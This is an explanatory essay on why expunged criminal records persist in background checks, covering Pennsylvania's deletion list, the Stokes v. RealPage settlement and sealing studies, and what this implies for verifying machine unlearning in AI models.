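# What the failures of record expungement teach about verifying removal of knowledge from AI models

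## What it means to expunge a record or to remove data from a model

Expungement is a legal order that destroys a criminal record or directs officials to treat it as if it did not exist. Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data or knowledge. Much of the early work on unlearning also responded to a legal demand, the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask companies to delete their personal data. In both fields, other parties have usually copied the information or built something from it before anyone asks for its removal, and the person who asks can rarely check whether it is gone.

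### Expungement and sealing

To expunge a record, in the dictionary sense, is to erase or destroy it. Sealing a record hides it from the public, but the record still exists and some authorities can read it. *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024), an advisory opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, makes roughly this distinction.

*Beyond Confidentiality* (2023), a policy brief from the Council of State Governments Justice Center, explains that "sealing" and "expungement" have no fixed difference in effect and that each state's statute determines what happens. Ohio treats a "sealed" conviction as one that never occurred, while a Louisiana "expungement" leaves the conviction standing. According to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *50-State Comparison*, Connecticut physically destroys an erased record after three years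 if the person asks, whereas California courts keep sealed convictions and may still disclose them to criminal justice agencies. Knowing that a court expunged a record is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone destroyed it.

*Zombie Records* (2022), a brief from the National Consumer Law Center, counted 45 states that let people expunge, seal or set aside at least some convictions. A state can clear its own files and forbid employers within its borders to ask about them, but an employer in another state can still ask unless that state has a similar law.

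Clearing a record worked fairly well when records were kept on paper. The CSG Justice Center explains that an employer once had to request a physical copy from the court clerk or another official custodian, so restricting that one file restricted nearly all access. Today the same history is easy to find online through background-check companies, mugshot sites, news organizations and social media.

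### One record, from the courthouse to the landlord

In an invented case, police arrest a woman for shoplifting at a pharmacy. The county court opens a file and posts the docket online, and a local newspaper prints a short report naming her. The prosecutor drops the charge, and two years later a judge expunges the record.

By then other companies have copied the court file. A data broker, a business that collects and sells personal data about people it has no direct dealings with, may have bought the county's cases in bulk. Upturn's *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers* lists state courts, police agencies and corrections offices among the original sources of this data, which often passes through further intermediaries. Other companies use software to copy records from the court's website. The broker sells its file to screening companies, which sell background checks to employers and landlords.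 NCLC notes that one vendor often supplies data to many screening companies. Each screening company keeps its own database. When a landlord submits the woman's name, the company searches for records that seem to belong to her and sends back a report. About 90% of landlords and about 94% of employers run criminal checks.

The judge's order reaches the first link of this chain. Sharon Dietrich, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, warns clients that a case can seem to be gone everywhere and then turn up in a background check from a source that missed the order. She calls this problem "ants under the refrigerator". A screening company that refreshes its database from court data looks for new and changed cases, but an expunged case simply stops appearing. Unless the company compares its old records with the court's current ones, it has no reason to notice. Dietrich, quoted by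 the Collateral Consequences Resource Center, says that screeners often do not make that comparison. An industry representative told The Markup (2020) that member companies leave such records out "if they know that the record is sealed or expunged", but a company that skips the comparison may not know. Some courts, starting with Pennsylvania's, now send buyers of their data a list of expunged cases to delete.

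Checking records also costs money. Court records cost RealPage, a tenant-screening company, 22 cents from a data broker and seven dollars to verify by hand, according to a federal market report cited by Upturn (2023).

After a company deletes an item, a vendor's next delivery can put it back, and a correction at one company may not reach the hundreds of others. NCLC describes a renter, Trevon Estes, whose landlord had filed an eviction case by mistake and then asked the court to expunge it. Nearly two years later, a screening company reported the case, and a prospective landlord turned him down. The same company then reported it again, and he lost a second apartment.

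The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires companies that sell background checks to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". In a 2024 opinion on background screening, the CFPB interpreted those words to require procedures that keep expunged and sealed records out of reports. The agency withdrew a large batch of its guidance in May 2025 (CFPB, 2025), and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* includes the background-screening opinion in its list. The statute remains in force, but consumers lost an official interpretation they could cite against a company.

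### How a newspaper report becomes part of a model

The newspaper report took a different road. Suppose an AI developer collected it, along with billions of other pages, to train a language model.

Such a model is a very large formula. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to each possible next word. The software then compares this forecast with the word that really comes next, works out for every weight which small change would have made the forecast better, and makes those changes. In symbols, one step is

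$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{old}}; x)$$

where $\theta$ is the full list of weights, $x$ is the text, $\ell$ measures the error of the forecast, $\nabla \ell$ lists how the error responds to each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then comes the next text, and the next.

Training on the report about the arrest therefore changes a great many weights slightly, and other texts change the same weights before and after it. Saving the report's update and subtracting it later would not remove its effect, because every later update started from weights that the report had already shifted. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that, unlike a record in a database, a training example cannot be cleanly located and deleted in a model's parameters, although it can easily be deleted from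 the dataset before training starts.

A model can store a training item even when the information is spread across its weights. Models reproduce part of their training data almost word for word, and one way to measure this is to compare models trained with and without a given item. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) gives the standard score, which is the probability that a model trained on all the data gets the item right, minus the same probability for one trained on the same data without the item. Unusual items score high. For example, if a training set labels one picture of a cat "chair", only a model trained on that picture will call that cat a chair. A private person's name in a single local news story seems to be the same kind of item, since little else in the data would lead a model to produce it.

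### Four things called removal

When a developer says it has removed the report about the arrest, it may mean any of four things.

The developer may have deleted stored data by erasing the report of the woman's arrest from its training files. This does not change a model that has already trained on the report, which can still connect the woman with the arrest when answering a user's question. The deletion can only affect future models trained on the cleaned files.

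To remove the report's influence on the weights, the developer must go further and produce a model like the one it would have had if the report had never been in the training data. Retraining from scratch without the report achieves this exactly. But the report may still be in an archive, and if a second newspaper rewrote the story, the new model can learn of the arrest there and repeat it. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that this counts as success, since the definition requires removing only what the model knew because it trained on those particular items. Bogen and colleagues offer a real example in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognizable Mickey because people had shared their own holiday photographs in which he appears.

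A developer might instead try to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill, wherever the model learned it. Here the target is the fact that police arrested this woman, and the report is only one text that states it. The developer could edit the model until it no longer links her with any arrest, but the file would stay on disk, and whatever else the model learned from the report, about the pharmacy or about how police stories read, would stay in the weights. The edit also doesn't control the output, because a user can paste the old report into the prompt and the model can repeat the arrest from there. It is also hard to decide which related facts the target includes. For example, should the model forget that a prosecutor dropped a charge against her, since anyone can infer the arrest from that? Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, raise the same difficulty with the fact that Paris is the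 capital of France, asking whether a model that forgets it must also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

Finally, the developer can block an output. A filter checks each answer and stops any that connects the woman's name to an arrest. Users don't see those answers, but the stored report, its influence and the knowledge all remain. The filter may need its own copy of her name to recognize what to stop. Bogen and colleagues observe that blocking can therefore require the operator to keep the information at issue. Blocking is the closest of the four to sealing, and it is sometimes all the law requires. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to suppress certain links in searches made from EU countries, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

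Researchers use "unlearning" for most of this, and proposals to define the word more precisely conflict. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) would focus instead on controlling a model's outputs. A company could therefore honestly report that it had "unlearned" the arrest and mean any of three different results.

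The difference matters most where training data taught a general ability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that the developer had no right to use. After "unlearning", the model fails the questions from that dataset. If it still solves hard problems of the same kind, and a model retrained without the examples could not, then the examples still influence the model in a way that testing it on the dataset's questions did not detect.

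### Exact and approximate unlearning

Removing influence has the most settled definition of the four. The full training set is $D$, the data to remove is the forget set $F$, and the remaining data, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set. The standard of comparison is a model retrained on the retain set alone.

But training involves chance. The initial weights and the order of the training texts are random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Retraining can therefore produce a distribution of possible models, some more likely than others. Exact unlearning produces models with the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to resemble a retrained one, but the distribution of models it produces may differ from that of retraining.

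*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) states that the only known exact methods for neural networks retrain all or part of the model. The best-known shortcut, described in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), splits the data into shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines their answers. To remove the newspaper report, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard contained it. This saves no computation if the forget set is spread over every shard, and a developer who did not train the model in shards cannot use the method afterwards.

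Approximate methods change the finished weights directly, for instance by adding carefully measured noise or by estimating how the weights would have settled without the forget set. A common way to say how close they come borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. For every set $S$ of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

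$$P[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

$$P[\text{retrained} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[\text{unlearned} \in S] + \delta$$

$P$ is a probability over the random choices in each procedure. $S$ can be any collection of models, such as all those that give the woman's name when asked who stole from the pharmacy. The number $e$ is about 2.718, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is zero or more, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. $\delta$ (delta) is an extra allowance, usually tiny. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

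Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of retrained models would name the woman, perhaps from the second newspaper's story. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so the chance that an unlearned model names her must lie between roughly 1.8% and 2.2%. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor is about 20 and the upper limit rises to 40%, so the guarantee would give her little protection even though it is mathematically proven.

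The lower limit rules out an unlearned model that never names her. Retrained models name her 2% of the time, so the second inequality would require 2% to be no more than 0.00001. Never naming her shows that somebody has intervened, but it is no evidence that the report's influence has left the weights. Yoon and colleagues make a practical version of this point about test scores. A model that refuses every question appears to have forgotten perfectly, even as its behavior moves further from that of the retrained model it should match.

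The condition also describes a procedure, so nobody can verify it by examining one finished model. Testing it directly would require running both unlearning and retraining many times and comparing the results, even though unlearning was supposed to make retraining unnecessary. The alternative is a mathematical proof, but Bogen and colleagues caution that such proofs rest on assumptions that working systems may not meet. They add that nearly all methods with such proofs come from work on simpler models than today's text and image generators.

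### Verification, audit and enforcement

Verification means establishing that a removal happened. An audit is an outsider's examination of that claim, and enforcement means compelling the removal or punishing its absence. Any of the three can exist without the others. The woman in the example can enforce the removal by suing under the FCRA if a screening company reports her expunged arrest. A negligent company owes her actual damages, and a wilful one can owe up to 1,000 dollars per violation without proof of loss, plus punitive damages. But people often see their reports only after a landlord or employer has rejected them, if they see them at all, so the remedy tends to come after the harm. NCLC has urged states to audit the companies that take court data and to cut off bulk access for those that fail, which would allow an outside check before the harm occurs.

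Xue and colleagues divide the evidence about whether data has been removed from a model into behavioural and parametric. Behavioural evidence comes from giving the model inputs and studying its responses. It includes membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Parametric evidence comes from the model's weights or from quantities computed from them. Most models run on their owners' servers, so outsiders without special access can test only behaviour, while the developer chooses which results to publish and, in some schemes, could forge proof of removal. The same model can also pass one test of unlearning and fail another.

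We can assess any claim of removal, for a court record or a model, by asking what was removed, what survived, who could check, and who could enforce the removal. In the case of the woman's court file, the order removed the court's copy, but the brokers' and screening companies' copies survived. Those companies could check their copies against the court's current records, but she mostly could not. She could sue to enforce the removal once she knew which company to sue. For the newspaper report inside the model, what was removed depends on which of the four removals the developer attempted, and the developer holds the files and weights needed to find out.

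## Pennsylvania's list of expunged cases and the RealPage lawsuit

In 2008 the Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts kept getting calls from people who had won expungements but could still find their cases on public websites. Its staff helped the callers one by one, then looked for a way to tell the companies that bought the courts' data which cases had been expunged. The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home* dates the resulting LifeCycle File to 2010. The file is a deletion list, which is a list of removed items sent to holders of copies so they can delete their copies too.

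### How the list works

Buyers get their copies legitimately. The Pennsylvania Code's *Requests for Bulk Distribution of Electronic Case Records* requires the courts to grant bulk requests for public case records, as far as resources and technology allow.

When a judge later expunges one of these cases, the administrative office adds it to the next LifeCycle File and sends the file free to the companies that buy its data. Each buyer checks its own database against the file and deletes any matches. The buyer's customers have to do the same if they keep copies. Sharon Dietrich explains in a 2016 article, reprinted in Community Legal Services' *Creating Opportunity Through Criminal Record Clearing* (2019), that the sales contract imposes this duty on "any and all downstream users" as well as on the direct purchaser.

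Accounts differ on how often the file goes out. Dietrich said it went out monthly, both in 2016 and in training slides from 2019. The Markup reported weekly updates in 2020. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Report Highlights Regulatory Interest in Background Screening Accuracy* (2019) summarizes a federal report that described "near real-time" updates in Pennsylvania and in Minnesota, which had adopted the same arrangement. The office may have started sending the file more often, or the weekly deliveries may also include other changes to cases. On a monthly schedule, a landlord could receive an expunged case several weeks after the judge's order, even if every company kept to its contract.

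The Markup reports that the office also audits buyers' data at random and cuts off companies that do not comply. An auditor needs little more than the list, since they can search the buyer's database for the listed cases and treat any match as a breach. This works because a copied court case is still recognizable as the same case. But a language model trained on a news report of an arrest has no entry for the report that an auditor could look up.

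The industry's structure also makes a deletion list more effective. Dietrich describes hundreds of screening companies, many of them small, in a market that nobody has properly mapped. The three largest produced 56 million background checks in one 12-month period. But nearly all screening companies start a check in a database owned by one of a few middlemen, so sending those middlemen a deletion list can clean the data that hundreds of companies search.

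Screening companies differ in what they do after finding a match. Many, especially the larger ones, report the case with little further checking. Others first send someone to the courthouse to read the file, and about 200 companies had signed a pledge to verify matches this way. A courthouse check catches expunged cases even where no list of them exists, because the file is no longer there, but the company has to pay for each check.

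Lawyers who sue screening companies say the list mostly works. Seth Lyons, a lawyer at Community Legal Services, told The Markup that "we actually don't see a ton of errors" with expunged or sealed cases in private background checks, and credited the LifeCycle File. Dietrich, in an earlier post for Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, wrote that such a list "usually works". These are impressions from client work, not counts, but the lawyers have no obvious reason to flatter the companies. The scheme also kept working when it had to handle many more cases, after Pennsylvania passed a law in 2018 that seals many cases automatically. By 2020, the state had sealed more than 35 million of them.

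Ohio tried to get the same result with a simpler system. A court rule there requires anyone who receives court data in bulk for redistribution to delete sealed and expunged information, but the rule is of limited use when a company cannot tell which cases it covers. Court News Ohio's *How Clean Are ‘Clean Slates’?* describes a pilot that might have given companies that information. The state attorney general chose a private company to direct background screeners to remove sealed and expunged records, and 205 courts sent the company 2,597 submissions in 2018. Court clerks reported frustrations, and the legislature repealed the program at the end of that year. Pennsylvania had an easier start because its court data was already centralized and a single office could compile the list.

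### Helen Stokes and RealPage

Police arrested Helen Stokes in 2008 over a domestic dispute and again in 2010 on theft charges, after she took her husband's ATM card for their joint bank account. Both sets of charges were dismissed, and both arrests had been expunged by March 2014. That October she applied for a lease at a senior living facility. The tenant-screening company RealPage sold the facility a report that included the arrests, according to court papers described in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Background screening company settles credit reporting case for $1M*.

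Two senior living centers turned down Stokes, who was 63. NCLC notes that the cases had been gone from all public records for more than six months. Even on a monthly schedule, the courts would have sent out about six LifeCycle Files in that time. According to the court papers, when Stokes suspected what had happened, RealPage did not give her a copy of the report or tell her where the records had come from.

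She sued in federal court in Philadelphia in March 2015, on behalf of consumers nationwide. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stokes v. Realpage* summarizes her complaint, which alleged that RealPage had a policy and practice of not updating its criminal records in time to remove expunged cases, and that it systematically failed to give people everything it held about them when they asked.

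The case then stalled for months while the Supreme Court decided *Spokeo v. Robins*, which held that a person suing over a breach of a statute must also show a concrete injury. RealPage argued afterwards that the plaintiffs had suffered only a technical violation. Judge John Padova rejected the argument in October 2016, and Dietrich, one of Stokes's lawyers, called that ruling a major factor in the settlement.

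Padova gave the settlement final approval in February 2018. No court decided whether RealPage had broken the law, so the claims about its practices remain allegations. The settlement's terms are on record and are narrower than most descriptions of the case suggest.

The part about expungement covered people on whom RealPage had prepared a report, between March 2013 and August 2017, that listed a case already expunged or sealed. A LifeCycle File also had to have identified the case as expunged or sealed before the date of the report. These people shared a fund of $143,000 equally, up to $1,100 each. For two years RealPage also had to keep criminal records identified as expunged out of "any database used to produce its tenant screening reports".

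Most of the money, $936,200, went into a separate fund for people who had asked RealPage for their own files and received a criminal record without the name of the vendor that had retrieved it. Payments from this fund were capped at $200 a person. Another group, whose disclosures had lacked full contact details for the agencies that enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act, got a promise of a complete list and no fund. The two funds total $1,079,200, which is the "nearly $1.08 million" in news reports. Only about 13% of the total was set aside for people whose expunged cases had appeared in reports, although The Markup wrote that RealPage paid more than $1 million over its alleged reporting of expunged information.

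The caps give a rough idea of how many people were involved. The expungement fund would pay exactly 130 people at $1,100 each, and the other fund would pay 4,681 at $200 each. These figures are probably close to the sizes of the two groups, since the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette put the whole settlement at more than 4,500 cases.

For a company that screens tenants nationwide, 130 people in more than four years is not many. The number may be low because RealPage applied the list correctly most of the time, but the definition also left out many people who might have had the same experience as Stokes. It excluded anyone whose expunged case came from a state with no LifeCycle File and anyone whose report went out before the next file was issued.

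Dietrich said the most important part of the settlement was that RealPage agreed to change its practices, because clients mainly want to know that their expunged cases will not come up again. The two-year term expired in 2020 and the case closed.

Stokes's suit was at least the fifth class action over expunged cases in background checks. An earlier one, against LexisNexis, involved a client of Community Legal Services who had lost a job opportunity because of a record expunged nearly two years before. LexisNexis settled, changed its practices and paid 300 people, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Preventing Background Screeners from Reporting Expunged Criminal Cases*. Dietrich acknowledges that some companies in Pennsylvania had not used the LifeCycle File or had applied it wrongly, but says they quickly corrected themselves once they faced a class action. By her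 account, then, the contract alone did not make every buyer comply.

### What a company can claim not to know

RealPage declined to comment to The Markup. The industry representative who told the outlet that companies leave out expunged cases they know about spoke for RealPage's trade association. Dietrich and Lyons had evidently heard this defence before. In their 2019 slides for other lawyers, they summed up the industry's position as a claim that companies would remove sealed cases "if ONLY they knew!"

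The defence is somewhat persuasive in a state that deletes its own record and tells nobody. Even then, a company could look up each case at the courthouse before reporting it, and Dietrich thinks the law requires roughly that. She argues that a company whose only way of learning about expungements is to wait for a wronged person to complain appears on its face to violate the federal accuracy rule. That rule concerns a company's procedures, so a company could violate it even if it truly didn't know that a case had been expunged.

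In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau obtained an order against two large screening companies, General Information Services and e-Backgroundchecks.com. Among other changes, the order required them to start using software they already possessed to identify and remove expunged cases.

A deletion list removes most of the remaining defence. Once the court has sent a file naming the case, a buyer that still reports it can only plead that it did not apply the file, or applied it badly. A company further down the chain can plead that its supplier never passed the file on, but the contract was supposed to prevent that. The list also makes proof much easier, because comparing the date of the file with the date of the report is enough, without finding out what anyone at the company knew. The expungement part of the RealPage settlement used this test to decide who would be paid.

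Companies that never bought records from the courts can most plausibly claim they didn't know a case had been expunged. A business that copies records from the courts' public website has signed no contract, and the courts have no reason to send it the list of expunged cases.

### Copies that no court list reaches

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, warns people who seek expungement that credit agencies and other third parties may already have their record, and that those copies cannot be deleted. This overstates the problem when a company buys records from the courts in bulk, because its contract requires it to delete those copies. The warning is more accurate for records that began outside the courts. An arrest, a prosecution and a prison term each leave a record with the agency that handled them, and an order that clears the court's file may not clear the others.

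Brian Miller was in an Arizona prison from 2005 to 2007 and later had his three felony convictions expunged by a court. When he applied for an apartment with his wife and daughter eleven years after his release, the screening report listed the three felonies and 26 more. According to his lawsuit against On-Site, a screening company that RealPage owns, the data came from the state corrections department's free inmate lookup page, and the 26 extra "felonies" were disciplinary infractions from his time in prison. One of them, recorded as sexual harassment, was a write-up for telling an officer to kiss his posterior. A list of expunged court cases would not have helped screen out those 26 entries, because they had never been court cases.

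The FBI keeps another set of records. In June 2023, Jacob Gates accepted a job teaching history at the Grier School in Pennsylvania, which required an FBI fingerprint check. The check showed that he had pleaded guilty in 2009 to two misdemeanor counts of trespassing. At 17, he had walked into a neighbor's open garage and taken a beer. A court had expunged the convictions in 2020.

In *Gates v. The Grier Foundation* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, Gates alleged that the school withdrew its offer and kept to that decision after he and his lawyer sent it the expungement papers. According to Gates, the school's lawyer replied that the school had "carefully" reviewed them and stood by its decision. The judge had to accept these allegations as true at that stage.

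Gates's federal claim was that the school had never told him of his right to dispute the report. Chief Judge Matthew Brann dismissed it but allowed him to try again. The school had already seen proof of the expungement and had not changed its decision, so nothing suggested that a corrected report would have saved the job. Gates had also not shown that the company that delivered the FBI results was the kind of business the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers. His other claim was under a Pennsylvania law that lets employers consider a conviction only as far as it bears on a person's suitability for the job. Brann found that claim adequate as pleaded, so he did not need to decide what difference the expungement made. But he noted that his court would have no jurisdiction over the state claim without a valid federal one.

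Expunged cases remain in FBI files often enough that Community Legal Services trains other lawyers to deal with them. It advises asking the state's central repository, often the state police, to correct the record with the FBI. Sealed cases are harder to correct because, as of 2019, the FBI could delete information but could not seal it in its own database. A case that Pennsylvania had hidden from most employers therefore still appeared in the fingerprint checks that schools, banks and casinos use.

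Expungement can leave a noncitizen worse off. Federal immigration authorities keep their own arrest records, which a state expungement does not affect, and an applicant for citizenship often has to prove how an old case ended. In some places the court destroys its file soon after granting the petition. This removes the proof the applicant needs, while the federal arrest record remains. Community Legal Services therefore tells lawyers to get certified copies of the court file for noncitizen clients before the judge signs the order.

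### Making buyers pass deletions on

In 2016, Dietrich proposed that every court system selling data in bulk copy Pennsylvania. Each would issue a list of expunged cases and, as a condition of sale, require buyers and anyone who got the data from them to use the list. It would also audit buyers periodically and follow up on complaints. Utah's contracts instead required buyers to refresh the data before using it.

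The National Consumer Law Center's *Broken Records Redux* (2019) proposes extending these duties beyond the courts to state repositories, counties and other public sources of records. Companies that get bulk data from these sources would need procedures for deleting sealed and expunged records and for ensuring that their customers delete them too. This could in principle remove some of the copies that a list of court cases misses, but each agency would first have to learn of the expungement.

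In 2022 NCLC widened the proposal again to cover companies that "purchase or otherwise obtain" court records electronically, which includes those that copy court websites. The proposed penalty for failing an audit was loss of bulk access. That is a serious threat to a data broker whose product depends on continued deliveries, but it would not affect a company that never had bulk access. A state would have to use something else against such a company, such as a suit by its attorney general under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

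## How often sealed records still appear in background checks

The lawyers who credit Pennsylvania's deletion list with keeping expunged cases out of background checks are relying on what they see in their own clients' reports. In *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (2025), Berkeley law professor Colleen Chien instead counted how many of about 200,000 background checks from one screening company contained a record that should have been excluded under state law.

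Chien's study covers laws that require the state to clear a record without waiting for the person to petition a court. Only a handful of these provisions were in force in 2010, but legislatures had passed more than thirty by 2024. Few eligible people clear their records by petition. In Michigan, only 6.5% of those who qualified did so, according to earlier research that Chien cites. The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for automatic clearing, helped fund her study, though several of the results are unfavorable to its cause.

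### What Chien counted

Chien looked only at charges that ended without a conviction, mainly acquittals and dismissals. The laws on sealing these charges are older and simpler than the laws on sealing convictions. Pennsylvania, for example, seals a dismissed charge soon after the case ends, but a misdemeanor conviction qualifies only if the person has gone years without a new conviction and owes no restitution. A state that struggles with the simple rules will probably struggle more with the complicated ones. Charges without a conviction also do harm. Chien cites research that associates a felony charge without a conviction with an 8 to 11% drop in employment.

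The checks date from 2017 to mid-2018 and from the first half of 2021, and most of them concerned people applying for gig work. Five states had both an automatic rule and enough cases to study. For each state, Chien turned the statute into a test that uses only what a background check shows, such as the court, date and outcome of the case, and applied it to the checks.

| State | Cases that should not appear | Share that appeared anyway |
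|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Acquittals and dismissals in magistrate or municipal courts after June 2011 | 0.1% |
| Connecticut | Acquittals and dismissals after January 2010, once 20 days have passed for an appeal | 1.3% |
| New York | Acquittals and dismissals after January 2010 | 1.6% |
| Pennsylvania | Charges without a conviction after June 2019, for people with no convictions | 2.2% |
| Nebraska | Acquittals and dismissals after January 2017 | 5.3% |

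The last column shows the share of checks that contained at least one such case, except in Pennsylvania. The law there seals individual charges even when another charge in the same case led to a conviction, so Chien counted charges instead. The average was 2% for the five states and about 35% for six states that had no such rule at the time (Arizona, Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas).

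Some of the records counted in the 2% may have appeared lawfully. Nebraska's rule does not protect people who are facing prosecution or who hold or seek public office, and a New York judge can leave a case unsealed if "the interests of justice require otherwise". A background check does not show these circumstances, so Chien could not account for them.

### Two percent of checks, a third of the people

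The comparison with 35% probably makes the laws look more effective than they are. Chien had checks from before and after the rule changed in two states, and both were well below 35% even before the change. In Pennsylvania, the share of charges of the kind the new law would seal fell from 7.2% to 2.1%. In Nebraska, it fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. Something other than the new laws must explain part of the gap between these states and the six without a rule. For instance, Nebraska already restricted some dismissed charges, and Chien's definition for Pennsylvania was deliberately narrow.

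The before-and-after figures are more useful because they show how many of the records that should have disappeared did. Suppose a company runs 1,000 background checks in a state with no sealing law. Of these, 60 show a dismissed charge, and the other 940 people never had one. The state then passes a law that seals all dismissed charges, but 20 of the checks still show one. The law has failed a third of the 60 people it was meant to help, yet the company can truthfully report that only 2% of its checks contain a restricted record. That figure is lower because it also counts the 940 people who had nothing to seal, and their checks can't show how well the sealing works.

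In general, if $b$ is the share of checks that would show a restricted record without the law, and $f$ is the share of those records that the law fails to remove, then the share $v$ that remains visible is

$$v = b \times f$$

Dividing Pennsylvania's 2.1% by its 7.2% gives a failure rate of 29%, and dividing Nebraska's 5.3% by its 16.0% gives 33%. The two states failed at nearly the same rate, but restricted records were more than twice as common in Nebraska's checks because Nebraska had more to remove. Chien uses this calculation to estimate that the states cleared two-thirds or more of eligible records.

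A missed record often matters a great deal to the person. Among people with at least one charge eligible for sealing, 66% in Pennsylvania and 47% in Nebraska had nothing else on their records. For these people, a single missed charge puts an arrest on a report that would otherwise be blank.

Chien calls the two-thirds figure a thought experiment, and it depends on large assumptions. She could not see the records the states had successfully hidden, so she inferred their number from the earlier checks. This works only if the people checked in 2021 had similar histories to the people checked before. Nebraska's later figure comes from just 647 incidents, of which about 34 should have been absent. The article also dates Nebraska's earlier checks to before January 2017, although it describes the whole dataset as starting in that year. Still, a regression that allowed for gradual trends showed a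 clear drop in both states when the rules changed. It is unknown whether the results hold for other screening companies, or for people applying for apartments and salaried jobs.

### Charges the courts never sealed

A restricted record can appear in a background check because a company kept an old copy or because the court never hid the original. Chien's checks were anonymous, so she could not look up individual cases to find out which had happened. Greiner, Stubenberg and Danser provide part of the answer in *Criminal Justice Record Clearing* (2025), which examined the court's own website.

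In early 2022, researchers downloaded public records of criminal cases from four counties in western Pennsylvania, including Allegheny County. The state had been sealing cases automatically for more than two years, so only cases that did not qualify for sealing should have remained public. The researchers wrote software to apply the sealing law to each charge and found about 200,000 charges that qualified but were still public.

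The main obstacle seems to have been poor data. A computer can seal a dismissed charge automatically only if the record shows the dismissal in a form it can read. More than 100,000 charges in closed cases had no recorded outcome, and nearly all of these dated from before 2007, the year Pennsylvania finished moving its counties to a single case-management system. In Allegheny County, several thousand charges had the outcome "Migrated Disposition", which shows only that someone had moved the file. The courts apparently concluded that they had no authority to seal a charge whose outcome did not match a category in the statute. Over 70,000 more charges, some filed as recently as 2020, had a final entry such as "Held for Court", which describes a step in a case and not its result. But bad data cannot be the whole explanation, because some recent charges clearly recorded as dismissed were also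 public.

The figure of 200,000 could be too high or too low. Greiner and colleagues admit that their software probably contains mistakes, because the law has many exceptions and some depend on a person's entire criminal history. But they also treated charges with missing or unclear outcomes as unknown, and many of those may have qualified for sealing.

Many charges were still public, yet few appeared in Chien's checks. One likely reason is that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already forbids screening companies to report most non-convictions more than seven years old. A dismissed charge from 2003 could remain on the court's website and still never appear in a lawful background check. The 200,000 also include some convictions, which Chien did not study.

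Between July and September 2024, Chien looked up 400 court records from the downloaded cases that the earlier study had flagged as wrongly public, and 48% were still on the court's website. So the state had removed about half of them in roughly two years. If a screening company had copied the rest from the website, its copy would have matched what the court was showing.

South Carolina, which had the lowest rate in Chien's study, also had the cleanest data. In other states, she found outcomes recorded as "Dismisse", "nolle prosse" and "dismissed — loe", which software can easily misread. South Carolina also lets the local courts that handle minor cases expunge their own acquittals and dismissals, while in Pennsylvania a central office sends out lists of eligible cases. Five states are too few to show that local expungement works better, but a clerk who handled a case is well placed to know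 how it ended.

### What people know about their own records

People whose records were cleared often don't know whether their convictions still appear in background checks. Edmonds, Prescott and colleagues (2025), in *The Expungement Process*, surveyed 1,439 clients of Project Clean Slate, a city program that helps Detroit residents apply for expungement. They asked everyone who reported receiving an expungement whether the conviction had since appeared in a background check. Ten percent said yes, 43% said no, and 47% did not know.

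Excluding the people who did not know, about 19% had seen an expunged conviction come back. This figure may be too high, because a person who loses a job over an old conviction is likely to hear about it, while a person with a clean report may never see the report. It could also be too low, because some of those who said "no" had probably not gone through a background check since their expungement.

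Chien's 2% is the chance that a single check contains a restricted record, while the survey's 10% covers all the checks a person has had since the expungement. Someone who applies for many jobs has more chances for the record to appear. The survey also concerns convictions, mostly cleared by petition and with a lawyer's help. Edmonds and colleagues expect people without that help to have at least as many problems and to notice fewer of them.

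Automatic clearing makes it even harder for people to know whether their records have been cleared. A person who successfully petitions a court at least knows that a judge granted the request. Michigan has no statewide system for telling people about automatic expungements, and 31% of the survey's respondents did not know whether they had received one.

*The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared the official state records of 101 people with two private background checks on each, one from a company regulated by federal law and one from an unregulated source. At least one false positive, meaning a charge that the person did not have, appeared in 60% of the regulated checks and 50% of the unregulated ones. These rates cover every kind of wrong entry, not only expunged records, so they do not measure how often expungement fails. The University of Maryland's *Study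 Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* (2024) explains that the participants were from New Jersey and that many errors arose because companies match records by name and birth date, while the police use fingerprints. One participant, who had two old drug convictions, had trouble finding decent work for decades. His checks also listed the charges of another man who had used a similar alias, including attempted murder.

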